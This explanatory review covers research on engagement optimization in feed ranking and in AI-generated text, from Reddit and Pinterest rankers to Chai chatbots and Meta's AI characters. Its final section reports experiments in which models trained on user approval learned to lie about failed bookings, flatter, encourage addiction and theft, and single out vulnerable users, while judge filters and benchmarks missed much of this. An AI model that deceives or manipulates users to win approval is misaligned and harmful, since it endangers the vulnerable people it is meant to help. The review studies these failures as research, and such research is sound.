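Moehring (2023), in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, estimated the effects of position and tailoring separately, without a randomized experiment. The study covers Reddit's largest politics community, where users share and comment on news articles. Reddit's code was public, so Moehring could recalculate the scores used to rank posts. When two posts have almost the same score, which one appears higher is nearly random, so comparing them shows the effect of position.

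Moving a post from second place to first increased its comments by 43.6%. This shows how strongly ranking directs attention, but not how much it adds to total engagement, since some of those comments might otherwise have gone to other posts.

Moehring fitted a model of users' decisions to comment and used it to simulate total comments under different rankings. Choosing the order that maximized engagement for each user raised total comments by only about 2% over the best single order for everyone. That is far less than the 35% on the Indian platform, though that figure was for time, not comments. One likely reason is that everyone in the community had already chosen to read about US politics. The model also described articles only by their publisher's political slant and credibility, so the tailored rankings could reflect few differences in taste.

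In the simulations, promoting credible publishers as much as possible reduced total comments by 5.0%. A compromise between credibility and engagement reduced total comments by 2.0% and raised the share of the average user's comments that went to highly credible publishers by 6.8 percentage points.

### Ranking on what users say they want

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed of each of 806 Twitter users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). They mixed the two sets together and asked the user about each tweet, including whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

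Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the ranked feed increased the time people spent on the site, but users rated the ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest ones. They rated the political tweets chosen by the ranker 0.18 standard deviations lower. The ranked tweets also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed made from the ten tweets that each user rated best. It contained less anger and less partisan content, almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and fewer attacks on the user's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Each simulated feed drew from only about twenty tweets, and nobody used it, so its effect on engagement is unknown.

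Other companies besides Facebook also use survey answers in ranking. In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed the researchers Jonathan Stray and Ravi Iyer about a workshop with staff from several large platforms. Stray said that companies train a model on some users' answers to predict how others would answer, using the same technology that predicts clicks. Surveys are useful partly because only 1% or 2% of users change the settings that control their feeds, though more use a simple button to hide a post.

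More recent experiments have changed the goal of live feeds. The largest is by Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, who recruited 9,386 people and ran the experiment for six months around the 2024 US election. A browser extension took the top 30 to 50 posts that Facebook, Reddit or X was about to show and reordered, replaced or added to them. Participants got either the normal feed or one of five alternatives:

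- a feed that favoured compassionate, curious or well-reasoned posts
- a feed that favoured those posts and also demoted insults and outrage
- a feed that included posts challenging stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans
- a feed that replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties
- a feed with extra articles from reliable news outlets.

On average, the five alternatives reduced active time by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by 19 seconds on X. They also slightly reduced hostility between the parties, by about 0.03 standard deviations, but users reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms.

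The small effects on time that Stray and colleagues measured came from adjusting an engagement-based ranking. Their extension mostly rearranged posts that the companies' own rankers had already picked, and it worked only on desktop computers. If the companies stopped predicting engagement altogether, the loss of time spent would probably be much larger.

Other tests also suggest that modest changes need not reduce use. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a system that reorders hostile political posts on X without the company's help. Milli and colleagues report that moving such posts down in a ten-day experiment did not reduce liking and sharing. The Bluesky researchers tested a third feed that limited the influence of very frequent posters and toxic posts. According to Northwestern University, users of this feed reported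 enjoying Bluesky more after the election than users of the engagement-based feed did. However, Stray and colleagues cite a field experiment in which Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that toxic content attracts engagement, so the loss of engagement may depend on how much toxic content a company removes and what replaces it.

A feed can also ask users about their preferences as they scroll. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) built a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that suggests preferences, such as avoiding video game clips, and asks whether particular videos match them. It then simulates viewing behaviour to steer YouTube's ranker, and inserts or removes videos directly. Over ten days, users wanted 49% of the videos in these feeds, compared with 20% for people who had to adjust a similar tool themselves. The study had only 15 participants, so the size of the difference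 is uncertain.

### From the next click to the next visit

Companies have also changed the period over which they try to raise engagement. Clicks are easy to learn from because they are frequent and immediate. Return visits are harder to learn from because they come later, and a company cannot easily tell which posts caused them.

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Pinterest, where people find and save images called Pins. The company looked for behaviour during a visit that predicts later use, then trained its rankers to encourage that behaviour.

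Wang and colleagues studied people who had used Pinterest on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them went on to use it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The best predictors of this change were saving Pins, moving from one Pin to related ones, and exploring several subjects in depth. More clicking on Pins predicted less use once the researchers adjusted for how many Pins each person had seen, though it had seemed to predict more use before the adjustment.

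The ranker now gives a Pin credit for what the user does after opening it. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the values of the user's next actions, the Pin's reward is

R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is between 0 and 1 and gives less credit to later actions. Suppose a save is worth 1 and γ is 0.8. A user opens a Pin about bookshelves, saves the next Pin, ignores the one after that and saves the third. The bookshelf Pin earns 1 + 0.64 = 1.64, even though the user never saved it. Pinterest predicts this reward for each Pin and adds it to the weighted sum that orders the feed.

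The company also tested a signal that penalizes Pins people open and abandon almost immediately, and another that gives extra weight to Pins that interest someone in a new subject. Each experiment on the home feed used 1.5% of traffic and lasted about a month.

| Signal added to the ranker | Visits with a meaningful action | Time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads and screenshots later in the visit | +0.36% | +0.10% |
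| Penalty for Pins quickly abandoned | +0.16% | +0.35% |
| Extra weight for Pins on new subjects | +0.10% | +0.15% |

Rewarding later actions also raised the number of people who used Pinterest each week by about 0.1%. All these gains were measured against a ranker that already predicted engagement, so they show the value of further improvements but provide little evidence about the value of ranking as a whole. They also don't measure benefit to users, since Pinterest counts a visit as successful if the user saves, searches for or clicks on something.

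Pinterest at first penalized any Pin that a user closed within a second, and the overall figures for the home feed initially improved. Over a longer period, however, less active users used the site less and returned less often. The company shortened the limit to half a second for those users, and the trend became positive.

A test at Facebook shows how long such problems can stay hidden. In 2019 the company removed its predictions of quality, such as whether a post was clickbait, from some users' rankings. Stray told Hendrix that people used the platform less without them. Iyer, who had worked at Meta, said that the quality predictions reduced engagement in the short term and that their benefit took two years to appear.

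### Effects that tests on individual users miss

Most of these experiments changed the feeds of a small share of users, which hides effects that pass from one person to another. Suppose a new ranking makes people post 10% more. If 1% of users get it, a typical participant's friends post only about 0.1% more in total, so the participant has almost nothing extra to read. If everyone gets it, the participant's friends post 10% more, and the extra posts may increase engagement again. This problem matters less on the Indian platform, where users rarely follow each other, than it would on Facebook.

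Small experiments also give creators no reason to change what they make. The Indian platform altered only 1% of users' feeds. If it had altered everyone's, creators of videos for unusual tastes would have struggled to reach their audience. They might have left, worsening the loss of engagement, or switched to material with wider appeal, which could have reduced the loss. Stray and colleagues expect their alternative feeds to reduce political hostility more if a whole platform adopts them, partly because creators would adapt.

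The effects over several years are the least certain. Stray and colleagues think their six-month study was long enough to reach a stable result, because earlier research suggests that users take about three months to respond to a change. Facebook's test is a reason for caution, as is the finding that ranking on X gradually changes which accounts people follow. Companies can also alter their rankers during a study without telling researchers. They could run experiments for years themselves, but they seldom publish them. The public knows about Facebook's two-year result only because of leaked documents and former employees.

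## Live tests of text written or selected to raise engagement

Several companies have run A/B tests to measure whether text written by a language model makes people use their products more. The results range from a 6.5% fall in visits to a 30% rise in the share of users still active after a month. The gains came from systems that used data on people's reactions to choose among drafts or to train the model that writes them.

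### Email subject lines at Nextdoor

Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, emails each user a single post that might interest them. For years it used the post's first few words as the subject line. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the company's attempts to write better subject lines with ChatGPT. Different groups of users received the same post under different subject lines, so the tests isolate the effect of the wording.

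Users who saw subject lines that ChatGPT wrote from scratch made 6.5% fewer visits than users who saw the post's own first words. For example, ChatGPT turned a neighbour's opening, "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get", into "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!" The new line was more informative, but its click rate was 56% of the original's, and Zeng and colleagues thought it looked like marketing. Telling ChatGPT to extract the most interesting part of the post without editing it reduced the loss of visits to 2.8%. Further changes to the instructions did not turn the loss into a gain.

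The company then trained a reward model on clicks. It used about 50,000 examples in which one group of users had received ChatGPT's line and another had received the post's first words. It kept only posts that it had sent at least 300 times and whose two lines differed in click rate by more than 10%. ChatGPT's line had the higher click rate in 40% of them. For each new post, Nextdoor sent whichever of the two lines the reward model scored higher. Compared with always using the first words, this raised visits by 1%, weekly active users by 0.4% and advertising revenue by 1%.

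The reward model predicted the better line only 67% of the time, compared with about 60% for always choosing the post's first words. When it chose ChatGPT's line, it was right two times out of three, but it chose that line for only 37% of the posts where it was better. These figures imply that it chose ChatGPT's line for roughly 22% of all posts, so most emails kept the neighbour's own opening. The replacements helped most when that opening said nothing about the post's subject. For a post that began "Good morning neighbors," for example, ChatGPT had picked out a later sentence about the writer's boyfriend leaving and taking the only car.

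Nextdoor tried two further ideas, which added little. Choosing among five ChatGPT drafts raised the average reward score to 1.42 times that of a single draft, but a live test of larger pools of drafts showed no clear extra gain in engagement. Technical differences between the test groups may have hidden a small gain. Nextdoor also trained a small model to write the lines that users had preferred. Most of that model's high-scoring lines were identical to the post's first words, so the company kept using ChatGPT.

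Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) write in *Large Language Models for Social Networks* that Nextdoor needed its own click data because what people find engaging differs between networks. It also changes over time, so Nextdoor retrains the reward model periodically.

### Predicting which headline people will click

ChatGPT has improved since 2023, but newer models still misjudge what people click unless they are trained on click data. Jung and An (2026) studied this in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, using records from the news site Upworthy. Between 2013 and 2015, Upworthy tested thousands of headlines by showing randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same article and counting the clicks. From each of the later tests, Jung and An took the two headlines whose click rates differed most clearly, for a total of 2,892 pairs. Random guessing would pick the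 headline with the higher click rate half the time.

| Model | Correct picks |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, asked which headline it would click | 53.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked which headline got more clicks | 72.1% |
| Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on click records | 83.2% |
| Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, trained on click records | 86.5% |

A tiny model trained on clicks therefore predicted them better than one of the strongest general models given only instructions. Question headlines account for some of the errors. They received fewer clicks in the real tests, but the untrained Qwen3 model preferred them, and Opus 5.5 predicted less than half of the drop. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) reports a similar error in GPT-4o mini. Click rates for question headlines were about 0.12 percentage points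 lower than for other headlines on the same article, and the model predicted a gap of less than 0.05 points.

Jung and An's pairs make the task look easier than it is, because the two headlines in each pair had clearly different results. *LOLA* (Ye, Yoganarasimhan and Zheng, 2024) used the same records but asked models to pick the best of all the headlines in each test, an average of 4.4. GPT-4 found the winner in 38% of tests, and a model trained on clicks found it in 47%.

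Ye and colleagues concluded that a model's predictions cannot replace live tests but can give them a starting point. Their method begins with the model's forecast, then shows a headline to more readers as it gets real clicks. In simulations on the Upworthy records, the method got 8–9% more clicks than an ordinary A/B test when there were few readers and 4–5% more when there were many.

Jung and An suggest that a click-prediction model could also serve as the reward model for a system that writes headlines, but they did not try this.

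### Training a model to write advertisements

Meta has trained a language model in this way to write text for advertisements on Facebook. When a business types the text of an ad into Meta's advertising software, the model suggests variations. The business can accept, edit or ignore them, and can run up to five versions at once. Facebook's delivery system then shows the best-performing versions more often.

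Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, compared two models for this tool, both built from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The first was trained to imitate good rewrites, some by a larger model and some by hired writers. The second, AdLlama, was also trained with reinforcement learning. Its reward model was trained on past ads from the same advertiser that differed only in their text and shared an image, title and target audience. AdLlama's training penalized drifting too far from the original model and writing at length.

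The experiment ran for ten weeks from February 2024 and included 34,849 US advertisers. Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click rate on their ads, about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The increase is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but given the standard error that Jiang and colleagues report, its true size could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created more versions of their ads, an average of 19.9 each compared with 16.8. They may have liked its suggestions better. But more versions also give Facebook's delivery system more to choose from, so part of the higher click rate may come from ranking. The experiment shows the value of training on clicks, but not whether AI-written ads outperform those people write alone, because it had no group limited to human-written text.

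AdLlama was trained on a single batch of past ad results. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding the results of its own ads back into training, so that the model could learn from styles that advertisers had never tried.

### Choosing among a chatbot's replies

A subject line or an ad needs only one click, but a chatbot has to keep people talking and bring them back. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the companion app Chai used best-of-N for this. Its users chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. The chatbot was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, which the company had trained further on novels because training on ordinary dialogue made it dull. It generated four drafts for each message.

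The reward model was far smaller, with 124 million parameters in the main test. It learned from what users did, without paid annotators. In one version, a reply counted as good if the conversation continued after it. In a second, it counted as good if the user did not press the button for a different reply. A third required both.

Chai gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days. The figures below compare these groups with users who received one draft without selection.

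| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of replies regenerated | 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 in every 100 new users would otherwise have been active after 30 days, a 30% increase would raise that number to 13. The retention figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points.

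Conversation length was a poor guide to retention. Selecting for longer conversations lengthened them the most but produced the smallest rise in retention. Selecting for replies that users accepted raised retention twice as much, even though it barely lengthened conversations.

Irvine and colleagues found explicit ratings less useful than users' behaviour. Users gave the maximum four stars to 84% of the replies they rated. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which could be due to chance, while models that predicted ratings of at least two or three stars lengthened them by 9–10%. Avoiding bad replies apparently mattered more than finding the best ones.

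Choosing from eight drafts made conversations 6.9% longer than choosing from four, and choosing from sixteen made them 13.6% longer. Each doubling added about the same amount, roughly as the bell-curve calculation predicts for small pools, and there was no sign of over-optimization. But doubling the number of drafts also doubles the computation and can slow the app down. When Chai deliberately delayed replies by two seconds, conversations became 6.1% shorter, which would cancel most of the benefit of going from four drafts to eight. The company stayed with four. It measured only how the number of drafts affected conversation length, so the effect of larger pools on retention is unknown.

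Training the reward model on ten times as much feedback added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, more than twice as much as making the model ten times larger.

One test measured the effects of changing the model that writes replies and of adding the reward model to select them. Replacing Chai's chatbot with another version of GPT-J, trained on different material, made conversations 16% longer. Adding the reward model to the original chatbot made them 37% longer, and making both changes made them 54% longer.

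GPT-J was already a weak model in 2023, so a single unselected draft was easy to beat. Current models write fewer bad replies, which leaves less for a reward model to screen out. The published paper has placeholders in place of some numbers, but the main results are complete.

### Meta's repeated training cycle

Meta has combined selection and training in its AI characters, which people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 versions of the underlying model, which the company developed between January 2024 and April 2025 from Llama 3.1. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it. Each new version went through roughly the same steps:

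1. Engineers collected recent conversations, filtered out private and unsafe material, and took a varied sample. No character could supply more than 3% of it, and at least 10% had to be opening exchanges.
2. Trained annotators read a character's description and the conversation so far, then picked the more engaging of two replies. They also marked needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor replies.
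3. Engineers trained reward models on the annotators' choices.
4. Several models wrote drafts in response to real users' messages. The drafts with the highest scores became examples for the new model to imitate, and the new model then went through reinforcement learning.
5. Candidates that passed safety and quality checks entered a seven-day A/B test. Typically 10% of traffic went to the new model and 10% to the current one.

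Conversations with the new version then provided data for the next round. In one A/B test, a model trained on conversations with the latest version beat one trained on conversations with older versions by 10.6% on one measure of engagement and 1.6% on another. The reward models also became outdated quickly. When annotators chatted with newer versions, an existing reward model predicted their preferred replies only 50–55% of the time, barely better than chance.

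Meta's two measures of success were these:

breadth = average share of days on which a user engaged

depth = total engagement ÷ number of users who engaged at all

Engagement could be measured by, for example, the number of messages sent. Suppose a seven-day test has four users. One chats every day and sends 70 messages, another chats on two days and sends 10, and the other two stay away. Breadth, the share of user-days with a chat, is 32%, and depth, the average number of messages per active user, is 40. If a better model leads one of the absent users to chat once and send four messages, breadth rises to 36%, but depth falls to 28. Breadth is therefore the more reliable measure, because it counts everyone in the test, while depth also depends on which users show up.

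The table gives the results for the eight versions after launch. The last two columns show how often a reward model scored the new version's reply higher than its predecessor's. One reward model was trained on public users' conversations and the other on test chats inside the company. Asterisks mark changes in engagement that could be due to chance.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Preferred by the public-chat reward model | Preferred by the internal-chat reward model |
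|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4%* | +3.5%* | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4%* | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1%* | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4%* | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

*CharacterFlywheel* counts seven of the eight versions as improvements. By the stricter test of statistical significance, five raised breadth and five raised depth. If each test compared a version with the one before it and all the gains lasted, they would compound to about 21% in breadth and 74% in depth. Week-long tests cannot show whether the gains lasted.

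Version 13 had the largest gain in depth, 19.4%, but part of that was probably a recovery from the unsuccessful version 12. Compared with version 11, the improvement would be about 16%.

Some of the growth came from pictures rather than better text. Version 9 let users ask for pictures, and Meta attributes a 1.7% rise in breadth to that feature, equal to the version's whole gain. Version 10 began sending pictures without being asked, and these were the main reason for its 2.1% gain.

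The training also changed the model in other ways. Between versions 1 and 8, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from 47% to 63%. Between versions 2 and 8, the share that broke the character's instructions fell from 27% to 6%. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, compared with 68.0% for Meta's general-purpose model of the same size. The A/B tests measured use of the product, so they don't show whether users were better off.

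### Why version 12 failed

Version 12 is a clear case of over-optimization in a live product. Its replies won 70.7% of comparisons under the reward model built from public conversations, the highest share of any version, but only 43.7% under the one built from internal chats. Depth fell by 2.9% among users, in line with the second result. Meta concluded that reinforcement learning had pushed the chat model towards kinds of reply that the first reward model could not score reliably.

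Meta responded by aiming to keep the preference rate below 65% and treating disagreement between the two reward models as a warning. The 65% limit fits the results poorly, because versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it on public conversations and still did well with users. Version 12 stands out more for the 27-point gap between its two scores, since no other version had a gap above 11 points. But with only one failure to learn from, Meta cannot know how reliable either warning is.

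The experience also discouraged Meta from using approval signals as its main reward. It had trained models to predict whether a user would continue within ten minutes or press the thumbs-up. In a small study their scores largely agreed with those of the annotator-based reward model, but they had several faults:

- Users seldom pressed the thumbs-up when a character asked a clarifying question, and often did so after the final answer. The predictor therefore favoured long answers over useful questions.
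- Approval was more common in some kinds of conversation than in others. The predictor could do well by recognizing, say, romantic role-play, without judging the reply.
- Users who were already happy tended to stay happy, so the predictor gave a reply credit for what had come before it.

Because of these faults, and users' habit of pressing the thumbs-up when saying goodbye, Meta kept annotators' choices as the main reward.

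Chai had large gains from the same kind of noisy signal. The results may differ because of how strongly each company optimised for the signal. Choosing the best of four drafts can move a chatbot at most 0.64 nats from its usual behaviour, while reinforcement learning has no such limit.

Some faults arose outside the reward model. In one experiment, Meta removed all emojis from the replies before the reward model scored them, so that emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chat model copied and amplified the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

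Over-optimization can appear even when a company rewrites only one email. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) describes 50 versions of a promotional email, 10 written by people and 40 refined by an AI. The team checked each round of refinement with two reward models, one trained on separate data.

| Rounds of refinement | Gain on the original reward model | Gain on the separate reward model |
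|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

On this scale, a gain of 0.36 means the reward model predicts that people will prefer the refined text about 59% of the time, and 0.16 means 54%. The first round improved the text by both measures. By the third round, the gain had shrunk by more than half on the separate model, but most of it remained on the original model. The team concluded that one round was best.

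### Where the gains came from

Of the four sets of experiments, only Nextdoor's compared generated text with text people had written themselves. ChatGPT's text did worse until Nextdoor added feedback from clicks. Chai, AdLlama and CharacterFlywheel each compared a model with an earlier or simpler one, so their gains are little evidence of how generated text compares with human writing. Meta's characters also did not start from a strong position among AI models, since annotators preferred version 7 to OpenAI's GPT-4o only 46% of the time just before launch.

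Much of the improvement came from ranking drafts. Chai's reward model only chose among drafts, and at Nextdoor, adding a reward model turned a 2.8% loss into a 1% gain. Meta trained its characters to imitate drafts that had already been selected in a similar way.

None of the four experiments tested tailoring to individuals. Nextdoor stored one subject line per post and sent it to about 600 people on average, and Zeng and colleagues list personalization as future work. AdLlama's reward model scored an ad's text regardless of who would see it. Chai and Meta each used one reward model for all users, so their replies adapted to a user only through the conversation and the chosen character.

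Click records suggest that a user's history could help predict what they will engage with. Jung and An asked models which article in a short list a Microsoft News reader had clicked, a task where guessing would be right 22% of the time. Showing the models up to ten headlines the reader had clicked before raised accuracy from 31% to 40% for their trained model and from 29% to 38% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. On a Chinese video app, a user's history helped Sonnet predict watch time but made almost no difference to the trained model. These are predictions about existing items, and a company would still have to show that it could write new text to match them.

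### Comparing the effects with those of feed ranking

Two recent ranking tests had larger effects than Pinterest's. *L2Rec* (2026) used a language model to improve the numerical descriptions of users and posts on a social platform with about 1.5 million daily users. In a one-month test, the click rate on the home feed rose by 9.2% and the reply rate by 3.2%. *MetaStrategy* (2026) added a small language model that writes strategies for ordering items on a large commercial service. Clicks rose by 2.1% in a seven-day test in July 2026. In both systems, the language model helps choose among existing items.

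The table sets the main results from feeds beside those from generated text.

| Experiment | Change | Baseline | Outcome | Duration | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Generated text** | | | | | |
| Nextdoor | ChatGPT writes every subject line | The post's first words | Visits | Not reported | −6.5% |
| Nextdoor | Reward model picks the subject line | The post's first words | Visits | Not reported | +1% |
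| Chai | Reward model picks from four drafts | One draft from the same chatbot | Retention | 30 days | +30.3% |
| AdLlama | Reinforcement learning on clicks | Imitation model | Click rate on ads | 10 weeks | +6.7% |
| CharacterFlywheel, version 14 | New chat model | Current chat model | Breadth | 7 days | +8.8% |
| CharacterFlywheel, version 13 | New chat model | Current chat model | Depth | 7 days | +19.4% |
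| **Feed ranking** | | | | | |
| Indian video app (Kalra) | Personalization removed | Personalized feed | Time spent | 1 month | −35% |
| Pinterest | Credit for later downloads and screenshots | Existing ranker | Visits with a meaningful action | About 1 month | +0.36% |
| L2Rec | Better descriptions of users and posts | Existing system | Click rate | 1 month | +9.2% |
| MetaStrategy | Model-written ordering strategies | Existing ranker | Clicks | 7 days | +2.1% |

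The baselines differ too much for the last column to show that generation raises engagement more than ranking does. Chai's 30% comes from adding selection to a chatbot that had none, whereas Pinterest's 0.36% comes from refining a ranker that engineers had tuned for years. Meta's characters also had more room to improve with each version than a mature feed does, because they were a new product with obvious faults. The Indian app is a fairer comparison with Chai. If removing personalization cuts time by 35%, adding it back raises time by 54% (from 65 to 100).

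The tested changes also affect some outcomes more directly than others. In the backyard chickens example, ChatGPT's subject line cut the click rate by 44%, but across all posts its subject lines cut visits by only 6.5%, partly because people also open the app for other reasons. Click rates on ads and posts are also directly affected by the change being tested. A click rate could rise by 9% in a feed, or 7% on ads, without any change in how long people stay or how often they return.

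The length of a test can raise or lower the measured effect. At Chai, the retention advantage grew throughout the month, so a seven-day test would have found a smaller effect. Meta's tests lasted only seven days, and some of the interest in a new version may have been due to novelty. Facebook's extra notifications and Pinterest's first penalty for quickly closed Pins both looked good early on but did harm later.

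The published tests probably also overrepresent successes. The companies' own employees ran and reported all four sets of tests on generated text, and a company has more reason to publish a method that worked than one that failed. Nextdoor's early losses and Meta's version 12 are public because each appeared in a paper about an eventual success.

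## Training experiments: what a model learns when user approval is the reward

A/B tests show whether people use a product more, but reveal little about how the model changed to cause this. To study this, researchers have trained models with simulated users' approval as the reward. Simulation also lets them study conversations, such as those about addiction, where experimenting on real people could cause serious harm. Models trained this way have learned to lie, flatter and encourage dangerous behaviour. In one experiment, a model behaved this way almost only with the few users who rewarded it for doing so.

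### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training and almost always behaved well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, and in most of them another copy of Llama played the user. Training repeated four steps:

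1. The assistant replied to a fresh sample of situations.
2. The simulated user rated the replies on a scale from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. A method called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) changed the model's weights to make the approved replies more likely and the disapproved ones less likely.

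The updated model then began the next round, and training ended when the ratings stopped rising. KTO can learn from replies rated one at a time, which is how companies receive thumbs-up data. In the basic experiment, the ratings were the only reward, with nothing extra for accuracy or safety.

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a wish to drink, gamble, steal and so on | To encourage the behaviour and leave out its dangers |
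| Booking | No mention that the booking had failed | To claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on actions | The user trying something risky and enjoying it | To play down the risks so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | Agreement with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets asked about taking medication from work and selling it to buy more tickets. The trained model praised the plan and suggested how to avoid getting caught.

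In the booking conversations, the software always returned an error that the user could not see. A model that claimed success therefore earned a good rating before the user could find out that the booking had failed.

The advice conversations came closest to manipulation in the ordinary sense, because the users began undecided. After the assistant's first reply, the simulation estimated whether the user would go ahead. Users who went ahead had a pleasant experience and tended to rate the next reply higher.

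The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters. A simpler method that only imitated the best-rated conversations gave similar results more slowly, so the reward, rather than KTO, probably caused the behaviour.

### Singling out 2% of users

In the first therapy experiment, every simulated user rewarded encouragement. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic, so they then made most users prefer honest advice. Each conversation began with notes about the user, like those an assistant might keep from earlier chats. The notes described vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

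Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while advising the great majority appropriately. Using a model trained on 10% vulnerable users, the researchers compared its replies to matched users. In one example, a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine asked whether to take a small dose to get through the week. The model urged him to take it when notes about him described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance. When the notes instead described him as willing to examine how his addiction affected his family, it challenged the idea and offered to help him find alternatives.

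An example with invented ratings shows why targeting pays:

| What the assistant does | Rating from vulnerable users (2%) | Rating from everyone else (98%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises everyone honestly | 5 | 8 | 7.94 |
| Encourages everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encourages only vulnerable users | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

Targeting raises the average rating by only 0.08 points, so a company that tracked the average might not notice it. The model could still learn to target users, because each round of training uses the extreme ratings. If vulnerable users gave the highest ratings, 2% of the conversations could supply almost a third of the thumbs-up examples.

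The model did not need a description of the weakness itself. In follow-up tests, half the users were vulnerable and the researchers varied the clues:

- When the only clue was the user's favourite colour, the model learned to target people who liked red. It learned this faster than with the gullibility notes, perhaps because its safety training had made it careful with gullible people.
- When there were no notes and the opening messages gave little away, the model struggled to tell users apart from one message but managed it with two.
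- When the opening messages were identical, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

Training on paid annotators' judgments carries less risk of such targeting, because the model usually has no information about the annotator and can learn only what pleases annotators on average.

### Attempts to prevent and detect the behaviour

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into each round of training. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when these examples made up 75% of the data.

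The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter, including one with a written set of principles and one with a five-point scale of harm. Filtering often helped, but no version was best in every setting. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the trained model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to recognize as deception.

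The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. In therapy and politics, it removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful habits from the borderline ones that passed the filter. In booking and advice, the judge missed much of the subtle steering, even though the researchers had told it that users could not see booking errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

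Standard tests often missed the change as well. On two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, the trained models often scored about the same as the original, and the model trained with 2% vulnerable users showed no difference. One of the sycophancy tests checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one, a situation very unlike that of a dependent user asking for permission to gamble. Adding safety examples to the training improved the test scores but left most of the harmful behaviour in place.

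The model's written reasoning was also an unreliable warning. When the researchers prompted it to explain its aims before replying, the reasoning almost always described harmful advice as good for the user. A judge model could detect open encouragement in conversations like those used for training, but outside auditors seldom have access to them.

### Are the simulated users realistic?

One objection is that the researchers built the result into the simulation, since they decided which users would reward harmful advice, made every booking fail and made risky choices turn out well. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate how often it does. The 2% result also means that only a small minority of real users would have to reward harmful replies. Users may do so because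 they like to be agreed with, because they rate a reply before its consequences appear, or because they cannot see what the assistant has done. Repeating the experiment on real users would be expensive and perhaps unethical.

This rebuttal deals well with the number of vulnerable users, but two doubts remain. Real users rarely rate a model's replies, so a small group of vulnerable users might provide too little data for the model to learn from. Companies also usually combine approval with other rewards.

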